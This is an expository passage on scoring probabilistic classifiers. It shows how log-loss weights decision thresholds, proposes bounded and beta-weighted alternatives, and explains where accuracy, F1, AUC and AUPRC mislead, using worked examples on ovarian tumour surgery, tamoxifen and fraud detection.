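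The two tests also explain how miscalibration causes harm. If a model overestimates risk, healthy people end up above the threshold and may lower the share of positive cases there to less than t. This is most likely when t is above the base rate. If it underestimates risk, sick people end up below the threshold and may raise the share of positive cases there to more than t. This is most likely when t is below the base rate. Dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100, as in the earlier example, would reduce its net benefit at a 10% threshold to 0, compared with 0.428 from operating on everyone.

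### Log-loss as an integral over thresholds

A decision curve evaluates one threshold at a time, whereas log-loss combines all of them. For a threshold c, let a false positive cost c and a false negative 1 − c, the costs for which c is the best threshold. The cost-weighted error of a prediction p is then

- 1 − c if the case is positive and p is at or below c
- c if the case is negative and p is above c
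- 0 otherwise

Suppose a score adds up these errors over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) at each. A positive case incurs errors at thresholds from p to 1, so its penalty changes with p at the rate −(1 − p)w(p). For log-loss that rate is −1/p, which gives w(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). A negative case incurs errors at thresholds from 0 to p, so its penalty changes at the rate p × w(p). For log-loss that rate is 1/(1 − p), which gives the same weight. Therefore

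log-loss = ∫₀¹ (cost-weighted error at c) × 1/(c(1 − c)) dc

Substituting each outcome confirms this:

- positive case: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from p to 1 of dc/c = −ln p
- negative case: ∫ from 0 to p of c/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from 0 to p of dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − p)

Buja and colleagues credit this representation to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Savage (1971) and, in its most general form, Schervish (1989). It covers all proper scores, which differ only in their weights. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2, since integrating 2(1 − c) from p to 1 gives (1 − p)² and integrating 2c from 0 to p gives p².

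The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) is also the rate at which log-odds change with probability. Log-loss therefore gives equal weight to equal distances in log-odds:

| Range of thresholds | Total weight under log-loss | Total weight under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% to 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.018 |

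Each further step towards 0 or 1 adds about the same amount of weight, so the total logarithmic weight is infinite, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes. Log-loss is therefore strictly a weighted sum over thresholds, not an average. With several classes, the decision at each threshold is whether to flag a case as a particular class, and the weight for each class is 1/c.

Log-loss also has a simple relation to the decision curve. Combining the integral with the formula for net benefit gives

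log-loss = ∫₀¹ (base rate − net benefit at c) × (1/c) dc

On a graph with a logarithmic threshold axis, this is the area between the decision curve and a horizontal line at the base rate, which is the highest possible net benefit.

### Gains at thresholds that nobody uses

Suppose a new model lowers the predicted probability for a negative case from 0.99 to 0.90. The log-loss on that case falls from 4.605 to 2.303, and the whole improvement comes from thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99, because both predictions give a false positive at any lower threshold and a correct decision at any higher one. A threshold in that range is right only if a false positive costs 9 to 99 times as much as a false negative. In ovarian surgery the false negative is the costlier error, so no surgeon would use such a threshold.

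The same applies to payment D from the earlier example, a fraud with a predicted probability of 0.35. Thresholds from 0.35 to 0.5 contribute 0.357 of its 1.050 penalty, and those above 0.5 contribute the other 0.693. A company that blocks payments with a predicted fraud probability above 20% would have stopped D, so none of this penalty reflects an error in the company's decisions.

### Restricting the range of thresholds

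In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers criticised the Brier score because it includes thresholds that no doctor would consider. In *A Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues respond by keeping the proper score but integrating only over a plausible range. For log-loss with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the penalties become

- positive case: ln(u / p\*)
- negative case: ln((1 − l) / (1 − p\*))

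where p\* is the prediction after clipping to the range from l to u. Dividing by the width of the range in log-odds gives the average cost-weighted error. This is the clipping described earlier for predictions of 0 and 1, but with much tighter limits. The bounded score is still proper. It is not strictly proper, because all predictions beyond the same limit receive the same penalty.

With the surgeons' range of 5% to 40%, the bounded score (before dividing by the width) ignores large changes outside the range and keeps small ones inside it:

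| Tumour | Change in prediction | Fall in log-loss | Fall in bounded log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.99 to 0.90 | 2.303 | 0 |
| Benign | 0.11 to 0.09 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Malignant | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 4.605 | 0 |
| Malignant | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

At a threshold of 10%, only the changes between 0.09 and 0.11 alter the choice of surgery.

Flores and colleagues tested the bounded score on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, where the decision is whether to offer tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Doctors have used risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, and modified one of the XGBoost versions to focus on the 2% threshold during training.

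| Model | Log-loss | Bounded log-loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost modified for 2% | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The modified model had by far the worst log-loss, but its average cost-weighted error in the relevant range was 20% lower than the others'. Moderate changes to the range's limits did not alter the ranking. Flores and colleagues also repeated the 2017 comparison with a bounded Brier score and got much the same ranking as with net benefit at a 5% threshold.

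Averaging net benefit over the range would be simpler, but the unit of net benefit changes with the threshold. Suppose patients all value survival at 1 but differ on the burden of treatment, c. Treating a sick patient then gains 1 − c, which is 0.95 for someone whose threshold is 5% and 0.60 for someone whose threshold is 40%. Net benefit counts both gains as 1, whereas the cost-weighted error keeps them different.

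*Aligning Evaluation* applies the same idea to uncertain base rates. Flores and colleagues fix the costs and average net benefit over a range of base rates, weighting equal distances in log-odds equally. They consider the full range covered by log-loss too broad for clinical use. A change in the base rate works like a change in the threshold, because the base-rate correction multiplies the odds of every prediction by a constant. If the base rate falls from 10% to 2% and the costs imply a threshold of 10%, doctors should act on original predictions above 38%. Averaging over base rates therefore means averaging over thresholds on the original predictions. The method relies on the same assumptions as the base-rate correction.

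### Weighting thresholds by how plausible they are

A range with fixed limits gives full weight to a threshold just inside it and none to one just outside it. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, use a smooth distribution of thresholds instead. They call a measure decision-aligned if, for some weighting of decisions, it always ranks models by the total cost of those decisions. For yes-or-no decisions with cost-based thresholds, log-loss and the Brier score meet this definition, but expected calibration error does not. None of the usual measures meets it when the task is to select a fixed number of cases, as when a fraud team can review only 100 payments a day.

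Schneider and colleagues call log-loss's weighting "pathological" because it is heaviest at thresholds where one kind of error costs almost nothing and always making the same decision is nearly optimal. They propose instead a beta distribution that peaks at 10%, with a median of about 15% and 90% of its weight between 3% and 36%. They trained ten classifiers on five datasets, drew thresholds from this distribution, and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each score's ranking of the classifiers matched the ranking by decision costs. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

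| Dataset | Log-loss | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Beta-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The beta-weighted score came first on every dataset, but the test favoured it because the thresholds came from the distribution that defines the score. The researchers also calculated scores and decision costs on the same test cases, so the results do not show which score best predicts the cost of decisions about new cases. Despite its supposedly pathological weights, log-loss did fairly well, beating the Brier score on three datasets and tying with it on a fourth.

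A more demanding test used real credit applications, where the costs, and therefore the threshold, differed for each customer. The beta-weighted score again matched the financial results most closely, even though the thresholds in one of the two datasets were very different from the beta distribution the score assumes.

A general-purpose distribution can still be badly wrong for a particular decision. The beta distribution gives only about 3% of its weight to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the whole range in the tamoxifen example. Extreme thresholds can also be relevant, because a low threshold is appropriate when a disease is rare and prevention is cheap.

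### When costs are unknown or change

Choosing a model by its score at today's thresholds alone may lead to one that fails when the costs change. The modified XGBoost model, which would have been rejected on log-loss, has a cost-weighted error that rises steeply at thresholds above the tamoxifen range. The model would be a poor choice if the drug proved more harmful than expected, or if another clinic wanted to use the same probabilities for a riskier treatment.

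Log-loss also provides a guarantee when costs are unknown. If a case has a true probability q and the model reports p, its decision is wrong only at thresholds c between p and q, where the excess expected cost is the distance between c and q. So if one score never gives a threshold more than K times the weight another score gives it, its excess loss is at most K times the other's. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, uses this principle to design scores for several plausible threshold distributions. By the same principle, the excess cost under the beta distribution above is at most 0.49 times the excess log-loss. A model whose log-loss is close to the minimum therefore makes nearly optimal decisions under that distribution, even if its developer never considered it.

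The guarantee is much weaker for a single threshold, where the excess cost is at most the square root of half the excess log-loss. An excess log-loss of 0.02 allows an excess cost of up to 0.1. By comparison, ADNEX's entire cost-weighted error at the 10% threshold was 0.038. This upper limit also doesn't determine which of two imperfect models is better, and the minimum log-loss is unknown outside simulations.

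Uncertainty about costs does not justify log-loss's particular weights either. Log-loss gives thresholds from 99% to 99.9% as much weight as those from 50% to 91%, which would describe few people's uncertainty. Clinicians who disagreed about the threshold for ovarian surgery still placed it between 5% and 40%. If they are unsure of those limits, they can widen the range. Schneider and colleagues tested a related case by moving the peak of the actual thresholds from 10% to 20%, 50% and 90% without changing their score. The move to 20% did not affect the score's agreement with decision costs, and the larger moves reduced it only slightly.

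How much the weights matter also depends on the model. Sharma trained logistic regressions on simulated data with four losses, then measured the highest excess cost across three threshold distributions. When the model had the correct form, log-loss had the lowest average at 0.00027, against 0.00030 for Sharma's own loss and 0.00032 for the Brier score, but these differences were no larger than the standard errors. When the model was too simple for the data, log-loss was the worst at 0.0177, while the other three were all close to 0.0170. If a model can represent the true probabilities, they are its target under every strictly proper score, but otherwise it must make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. Buja and colleagues likewise expect tailored weights to help linear models more than flexible ones.

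Schneider and colleagues warn that researchers could also abuse a restricted score by choosing a distribution that favours their preferred model. They recommend stating the distribution and reporting log-loss alongside the new score. Plotting each model's cost-weighted error against the threshold shows whether the choice of distribution can affect the ranking. If one model has the lower error at every threshold, it ranks higher under every proper score, whatever the weights. The choice of model depends on the distribution only if the curves cross, and then it depends on which side of the crossing the thresholds are likely to lie.

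## What accuracy, F1 and AUC detect and miss

Log-loss and the Brier score change whenever a single predicted probability changes. Accuracy and F1 change only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold, and AUC changes only when the order of a positive and a negative case changes. The table shows four separate changes to the ten payments used earlier, with the threshold at 0.3:

| Change | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Log-loss | Brier score |
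|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.314 | 0.094 |
| Fraud A from 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.305 | 0.093 |
| Genuine payment C from 0.40 to 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.938 | 0.302 | 0.088 |
| Fraud D from 0.35 to 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.348 | 0.108 |
| Every probability divided by 100 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.875 | 1.038 | 0.198 |

Dividing every probability by 100 more than triples the log-loss but leaves the AUC at 0.875. The rule no longer flags anything, so F1 falls to 0. Accuracy stays at 0.80 because the two frauds the rule now misses offset the two genuine payments it no longer flags.

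F1 also misses this kind of error if researchers choose the threshold afterwards. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score ranking cases in the same order as their true probabilities can reach the highest possible F1 at some threshold. In the payments example, where the predicted probabilities were divided by 100, a threshold of 0.003 brings F1 back to 0.67. The highest F1 over all thresholds therefore measures ranking, like AUC, and cannot reveal miscalibration.

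In *Aligning Evaluation*, Flores and colleagues describe a case where AUC missed poor calibration in APACHE IV, an intensive care scoring system that predicts death in hospital. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, even though the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. They warn that the public dataset they used had too few African American patients to support a general conclusion.

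### Accuracy can favour the wrong probabilities

Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, which suits a threshold of 0.5. At other thresholds, a model with wrong probabilities can have higher accuracy than one with correct probabilities. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of a disease and doctors treat anyone above 10%. A model that correctly predicts 20% leads them to treat everyone, for an accuracy of 0.20. A model that wrongly predicts 5% leads them to treat no one, for an accuracy of 0.80. A 10% threshold implies a weight of 1 for each unnecessary treatment and 9 for each missed case. With these weights, the correct model's 800 unnecessary treatments total 800, and the wrong model's 200 missed cases total 1,800.

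Van Calster and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 2,000 datasets with 1,000 people each and a base rate of 30%. They compared the true probabilities with distorted versions. Each distortion divided the probabilities below a cut-off by ten and moved the others nine-tenths of the way to 1.

| Measure | True probabilities | Distorted, cut-off at the base rate | Distorted, cut-off at 50% |
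|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.1 | 0.408 | 0.678 | 0.737 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Log-loss | 0.530 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.096 |

With the cut-off at 50%, a threshold of 0.1 on the distorted probabilities flags exactly the people whose true risk is at least 50%. This rule maximizes accuracy but serves doctors poorly if they want to treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. One of the distorted versions also had a higher F1 than the true probabilities.

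Recalibrating the ovarian tumour model ADNEX had a similar effect on real data. It lowered the log-loss from 0.414 to 0.377 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. At the 10% threshold, however, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76. ADNEX had underestimated risk, so recalibration moved more women above the threshold. This found 13 more cancers but added 105 unnecessary advanced operations, a net increase of 92 errors. Surgeons who accept nine unnecessary operations per cancer found would still consider this a slight improvement, because they would accept up to 117 for 13 cancers.

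Accuracy is also easy to inflate when positive cases are rare. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a rule that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### F1 depends on which class is positive

F1 doesn't give a high score to a rule that flags nothing, because its formula leaves out true negatives. Adding 1,000 genuine payments that the rule correctly doesn't flag raises the accuracy for the ten payments from 0.80 to 0.998, while F1 remains 0.67. Leaving out true negatives makes sense for a search engine, where the number of irrelevant documents it excludes doesn't matter. In medicine, a true negative is a healthy person who avoids an unnecessary treatment, and F1 doesn't count that benefit.

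Because F1 ignores true negatives, it also depends on which class is called positive. ADNEX's F1 at the 10% threshold is 0.82 with malignant tumours as the positive class and 0.76 with benign tumours, for the same predictions. The choice can also affect which threshold looks better. For the ten payments, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 both give an F1 of 0.67 when fraud is the positive class. When genuine payments are the positive class, F1 is 0.94 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.86 at the 0.3 threshold.

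### The threshold that maximises F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1. A short argument shows why. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases, so

F1 = 2TP / (flagged cases + positive cases)

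F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and exactly 1 to the denominator. In a large dataset, this raises F1 if 2p is greater than the current F1. F1 therefore keeps rising as cases are flagged from the highest probability down, until p falls to half of F1.

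Suppose a calibrated model divides 1,000 patients into four groups:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the disease | F1 if doctors treat this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 0.52 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 0.28 |

The highest F1 is 0.52, and the best threshold for F1 is half of that, 26%, so doctors treat the first two groups. This results in 180 unnecessary treatments and 40 missed cases. If a missed case does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 10%, so doctors also treat the patients at 15%. Unnecessary treatments then rise to 350 and missed cases fall to 10. Counting each unnecessary treatment as one unit of harm, the total falls from 540 to 440.

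The two thresholds differ because the F1 threshold depends on the other patients' risks. If a second clinic sees only the two lower-risk groups, its highest F1 is 0.25 and its F1 threshold is 12.5%. A patient with a 15% risk would receive treatment there but not at the first clinic, although the benefits and harms of treatment are the same. Lipton and colleagues contrast the F1 threshold with thresholds that depend only on how harmful each type of error is.

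The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so it rises as the model improves. If the highest F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10%, which means tolerating up to nine false positives for each additional true positive. If it is 0.9, the threshold is 45%, and the limit falls to about 1.2, even though missing a disease is just as harmful with a better model. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50%, even when a false positive does more harm than a false negative.

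If a model has no useful information and predicts the base rate for every case, flagging every case maximises F1. With fraud at 0.1%, blocking every payment gives an F1 of 0.002, while blocking none gives 0. Lipton and colleagues warn of a similar problem in tagging biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If a model loses the information it needs to predict a rare term, maximising the average F1 over all terms leads it to assign that term to many articles.

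### The STRATOS ratings

Van Calster and colleagues' review for STRATOS rated 32 measures on whether they were proper and whether they had a clear focus, either on statistical performance alone or on decisions, with the harms of errors weighed explicitly.

| Rating | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria | 17 | AUC, six calibration measures, log-loss, the Brier score and five related measures, net benefit and two related measures |
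| Clear focus but not proper | 12 | Accuracy, precision, recall and nine others |
| Proper but no clear focus | 2 | Area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUC |
| Meets neither | 1 | F1 |

F1 fails the second criterion because it ignores true negatives, which implies a judgement about which outcomes matter without considering the consequences of a particular decision. Accuracy meets the criterion because it is purely statistical. The review advises against using either measure for models that support medical decisions. It accepts precision and recall as descriptive measures if researchers report precision with negative predictive value, and recall with specificity. It makes no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where the number of true negatives is not well defined.

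AUC meets both criteria but is not strictly proper and cannot detect miscalibration, so meeting them does not make a measure sufficient. The rating of expected calibration error (ECE) as strictly proper is doubtful, because predicting the base rate for everyone gives an ECE of zero, as the true probabilities would. The simulation that illustrates the ratings did not include a model that does this.

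### AUC and precision-recall curves for rare events

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Many researchers prefer it to the ROC curve for rare events, and use the area under it (AUPRC) instead of AUC. AUPRC is usually calculated as average precision, which is the precision at the rank of each positive case, averaged over all positive cases. For the ten payments it is 0.75, the average of 1 for fraud A and 0.5 for fraud D.

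The argument for precision-recall curves is that a low false positive rate can hide many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a rule has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 800 frauds and 9,990 genuine payments, so its precision is only 7%. Halving the false positive rate at the same recall nearly doubles the precision, to 14%, but moves the rule only half a percentage point along the horizontal axis of the ROC plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can therefore mislead readers about a classifier's reliability on imbalanced data.

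This view remains common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, gives the same reason for recommending precision-recall curves for imbalanced data. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which tests a classification method on data including card payments with a fraud rate of 0.17%, argues that the many negative cases can dominate AUC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC for tasks that must limit the share of false alarms among flagged cases. It instead averages the highest recall achievable under each such limit.

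McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that AUPRC is generally better for rare events. They show that

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (FPR / share of cases flagged)

where FPR is the false positive rate, b is the base rate, and both averages are over thresholds set at the scores of the positive cases. For models tested on the same data, the only difference that matters is the division by the share of cases flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives more weight to errors among the highest-scoring cases.

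Take ten cases, with the two positive ones ranked second and ninth, and correct one error at a time:

| Ranking | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.361 |
| Positive case moves from second to first | 0.563 | 0.611 |
| Positive case moves from ninth to eighth | 0.563 | 0.375 |

Both corrections raise AUC by the same amount, but the one at the top raises AUPRC 18 times as much. Whether that is desirable depends on the task. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top cases matter, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUC when the harm from errors is unknown, or when missed cases are the main concern, as in cancer screening. The screening example is a stronger argument against AUPRC than for AUC, because AUC doesn't give extra weight to low-scoring positive cases either.

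They also argue that AUPRC can be unfair. When one group has a much higher base rate than another, its members tend to have the highest scores, so choosing models by AUPRC favours improvements for that group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting changes by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group, and in one version worsened it within the 1% group. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking within both. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias towards the group with the higher base rate grew as the base rates diverged.

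McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. Van Calster and colleagues also reject the claim that AUC is misleading for rare events. They write that AUPRC is usually lower than AUC because it measures something different, and that its value depends on the base rate.

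Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a curve with the area under it. McDermott and colleagues accept that a precision-recall curve may be useful to people planning to use a model, since it shows how many false alarms to expect, but that doesn't necessarily make the area under it the best way to choose between models. If a fraud team can review only 100 payments a day, AUPRC, which emphasizes the top of the ranking, fits its needs better than AUC, which weights the whole ranking equally. Precision among the 100 top-ranked payments fits them better still.

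### When a wrong top choice has a better log-loss

With three or more classes, log-loss and accuracy can rank two predictions differently. If the true class gets a probability of 0.40 and another class gets 0.60, the top choice is wrong and the log-loss is 0.916. If the true class gets 0.35 and two others get 0.33 and 0.32, the top choice is right but the log-loss is higher, at 1.050. This cannot happen with two classes, because the top choice is right only if the true class has a probability of at least 0.5. With c classes, a correct top choice can have a log-loss as high as ln c, and a wrong one can have a log-loss as low as ln 2.

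In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) studies scores that avoid this conflict by scoring every correct top choice better than every wrong one, a property he calls superiority. Log-loss gains this property if each wrong top choice receives an extra penalty greater than ln(c/2), where c is the number of classes. For three classes this threshold is 0.405, which would raise the score of 0.916 to 1.322, above the highest possible log-loss for a correct choice, 1.099. For two classes the threshold is zero. The penalised score is still strictly proper, provided that a fixed rule decides ties.

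The penalty makes the score depend more on the number of errors and less on the quality of the probabilities. Ahmadian tested the penalty on image classifiers by using the penalised score to choose which training epoch to keep. The table gives averages for four difficult tasks with ten classes. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 values.

| Penalty added to log-loss | Macro-F1 | ECE | Log-loss on test data |
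|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.626 | 0.176 | 1.227 |
| 1.609, just above the minimum | 0.641 | 0.209 | 1.235 |
| 2.303, from an earlier paper | 0.648 | 0.226 | 1.245 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Calibration error and log-loss rose with every increase in the penalty. The gain in macro-F1 is less certain. In Ahmadian's formal test of the two middle penalties, across eight combinations of dataset and difficulty, macro-F1 differed by an average of 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. On a separate task with 47 classes, larger penalties worsened calibration without improving macro-F1. Choosing the epoch directly by its error rate or macro-F1 worked about as well as using a very large penalty.

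Higher accuracy is useful only if the decision is to pick the most probable class, which assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a model gives a malignant tumour a 40% probability of malignancy, its most probable class is benign, which is wrong. But surgeons who choose advanced surgery whenever the risk of malignancy is at least 10% would still perform the right operation.

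## Why log-loss can improve while decisions barely change

A decision changes only when a predicted probability crosses the decision threshold, so developers can lower a model's log-loss considerably without changing which patients doctors treat or which payments a company blocks.

Suppose a model gives 500 cases a probability of 0.99, and 450 of them are positive. It gives another 500 a probability of 0.01, and 50 of them are positive. The observed frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, so the model is overconfident. Recalibration replaces its two outputs with those frequencies.

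| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.470 | 0.325 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AUC | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Log-loss falls by 31%, but no case crosses 0.5 and the ranking does not change, so the other three measures stay the same.

A threshold of 0.05, which is right if a missed case costs 19 times as much as a false positive, gives a different result. The original model leaves the 500 cases at 0.01 below this threshold, so it misses 50 positive cases, and it has 50 false positives in the other group. If a false positive costs 1, the total cost is 50 × 19 + 50 = 1,000. The recalibrated model puts all 1,000 cases above the threshold, so it misses none and has 500 false positives, for a total cost of 500.

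| Threshold | Cost of a missed case | Decisions changed | Total cost before | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 500 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.08 | 11.5 | 500 | 625 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The same 500 decisions change at each of the three lowest thresholds, but the saving shrinks from 2,000 to 125. If n cases move above a threshold t, and a share c of them are positive, then

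saving = n × (c − t) / t

in units of one false positive. At 0.05 this gives 500 × (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 500. The saving is small if few cases cross the threshold, or if the cases that cross have an actual risk close to it.

At these low thresholds, the recalibrated model flags every case, which a hospital could do without a model. The original model did worse than that, so the improvement comes only from removing the harm it caused and doesn't make the recalibrated model useful there.

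In the earlier integral over thresholds, half of the fall in log-loss comes from thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 and half from thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99, so a user whose threshold is between 0.1 and 0.9 gains nothing.

### Three ways to lower log-loss without changing a decision

Recalibration can improve log-loss while leaving most cases on the same side of the decision threshold. Most recalibration methods apply an increasing function g to the model's outputs, so acting on new probabilities above a threshold t is the same as acting on old probabilities above g⁻¹(t). Decisions change only for cases whose old probabilities lie between t and g⁻¹(t). Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it changes no decisions at that threshold. At a threshold of 10%, however, a temperature of 1.67 moves every case with an old probability between 2.5% and 10% above the threshold.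 The effect on decisions depends on how many cases lie in that interval, which log-loss does not measure.

**Selecting a fixed number of cases.** Suppose a fraud team reviews the 100 payments with the highest fraud probabilities out of 10,000. The model gives 100 payments a probability of 60%, and 30 of them are frauds. It gives the other 9,900 a probability of 2%, and 20 of them are frauds. Recalibrating these probabilities to 30% and 0.2% lowers the log-loss from 0.036 to 0.021, a fall of 43%. The team still reviews the same 100 payments and finds the same 30 frauds, because the selection depends only on how the payments rank. However, the team's manager can now use the probabilities to predict 30 frauds among the reviewed payments instead of 60.

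The list can change if the team ranks payments by expected loss, which is the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount. Before recalibration, a $50 payment at 60% has an expected loss of $30 and ranks below a $2,000 payment at 2%, which has an expected loss of $40. Afterwards, the expected losses are $15 and about $4, so the order reverses.

Correcting a few confident errors can lower log-loss without changing any decisions. Suppose a model gives 20 positive cases among 10,000 a probability of 0.0001, and a new version changes only these predictions, raising them to 0.01. The log-loss on each of these cases falls by ln 100, or 4.605, so the average over all cases falls by 0.0092. If 1% of all cases are positive, that is 16% of the log-loss of a model that always predicts the base rate. But with a decision threshold of 0.05, the classifier still misses all 20 cases.

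A real model could rarely raise the probabilities of those 20 positive cases alone, since it makes predictions without access to the labels. If the 20 cases belong to a group of 2,000 similar cases, the new version must give all 2,000 a probability of 0.01. The 1,980 negative cases then incur slightly higher penalties, and the average log-loss falls by 0.0072 instead.

A much smaller improvement in log-loss can matter far more near the decision threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases have an actual risk of 8%, and a new version raises their predictions from 4.9% to 5.1%. The expected log-loss falls by only 0.00025, but all 2,000 cases cross the 5% threshold. With a cost of 19 per missed case, the expected cost for this group falls from 3,040 to 1,840.

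### Recalibrating the ovarian tumour model

Recalibrating the ADNEX model, by contrast, changed many decisions but hardly changed their total value. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it on the same 894 women with a method similar to Platt scaling. The table shows the results, with all the counts and the last three measures at a threshold of 10%. The counts after recalibration were calculated from the published recall and specificity (the share of benign tumours below the threshold).

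| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-loss | 370 | 337 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Women above the threshold | 578 | 696 |
| With a malignant tumour | 414 | 427 |
| With a benign tumour | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The second log-loss in the preprint's table, 377, is a misprint for 337. The same table gives a log-likelihood of −337 and a confidence interval for the log-loss from 307 to 368.

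Recalibration moved 118 women above the threshold, and 13 of them (11%) had cancer, barely more than the 10% at which surgeons are indifferent between the two operations. If an unnecessary advanced operation counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 9, then by the formula above, total harm falls by 118 × (0.110 − 0.1) / 0.1, or about 12 units, from 344 to 332. Accuracy nevertheless falls by ten percentage points, because it counts both kinds of error equally. The journal version of the review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), describes accuracy and all other classification measures as improper unless the threshold is 0.5 or equals the base rate.

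With a calibration slope of 0.93 and an intercept of about 0.8, a recalibrated probability of 10% corresponds to an original prediction of about 4%. The 118 women who crossed the 10% threshold therefore had original predictions between about 4% and 10%, and recalibrated probabilities between 10% and about 22%. Their observed frequency of cancer was 11%, near the bottom of the recalibrated range. Recalibration may therefore have raised low predictions too far, although 13 cancers are too few to rule out chance.

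Recalibration raised the threshold with the lowest expected cost from 6% to 15%, but that cost stayed at 0.355 per woman. The women's order by predicted risk had not changed, so both thresholds selected the same group for advanced surgery. A hospital with enough outcome data to tune its own threshold could therefore make the same decisions with either version of the model. Recalibration matters more to surgeons who derive a threshold of 10% from the harms of each error and apply it directly to the model's output.

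### When log-loss worsens and accuracy improves

Log-loss and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In the best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on the CIFAR-100 photographs (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to a tenth of its value. Test error and log-loss both fell immediately. Log-loss then rose during the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

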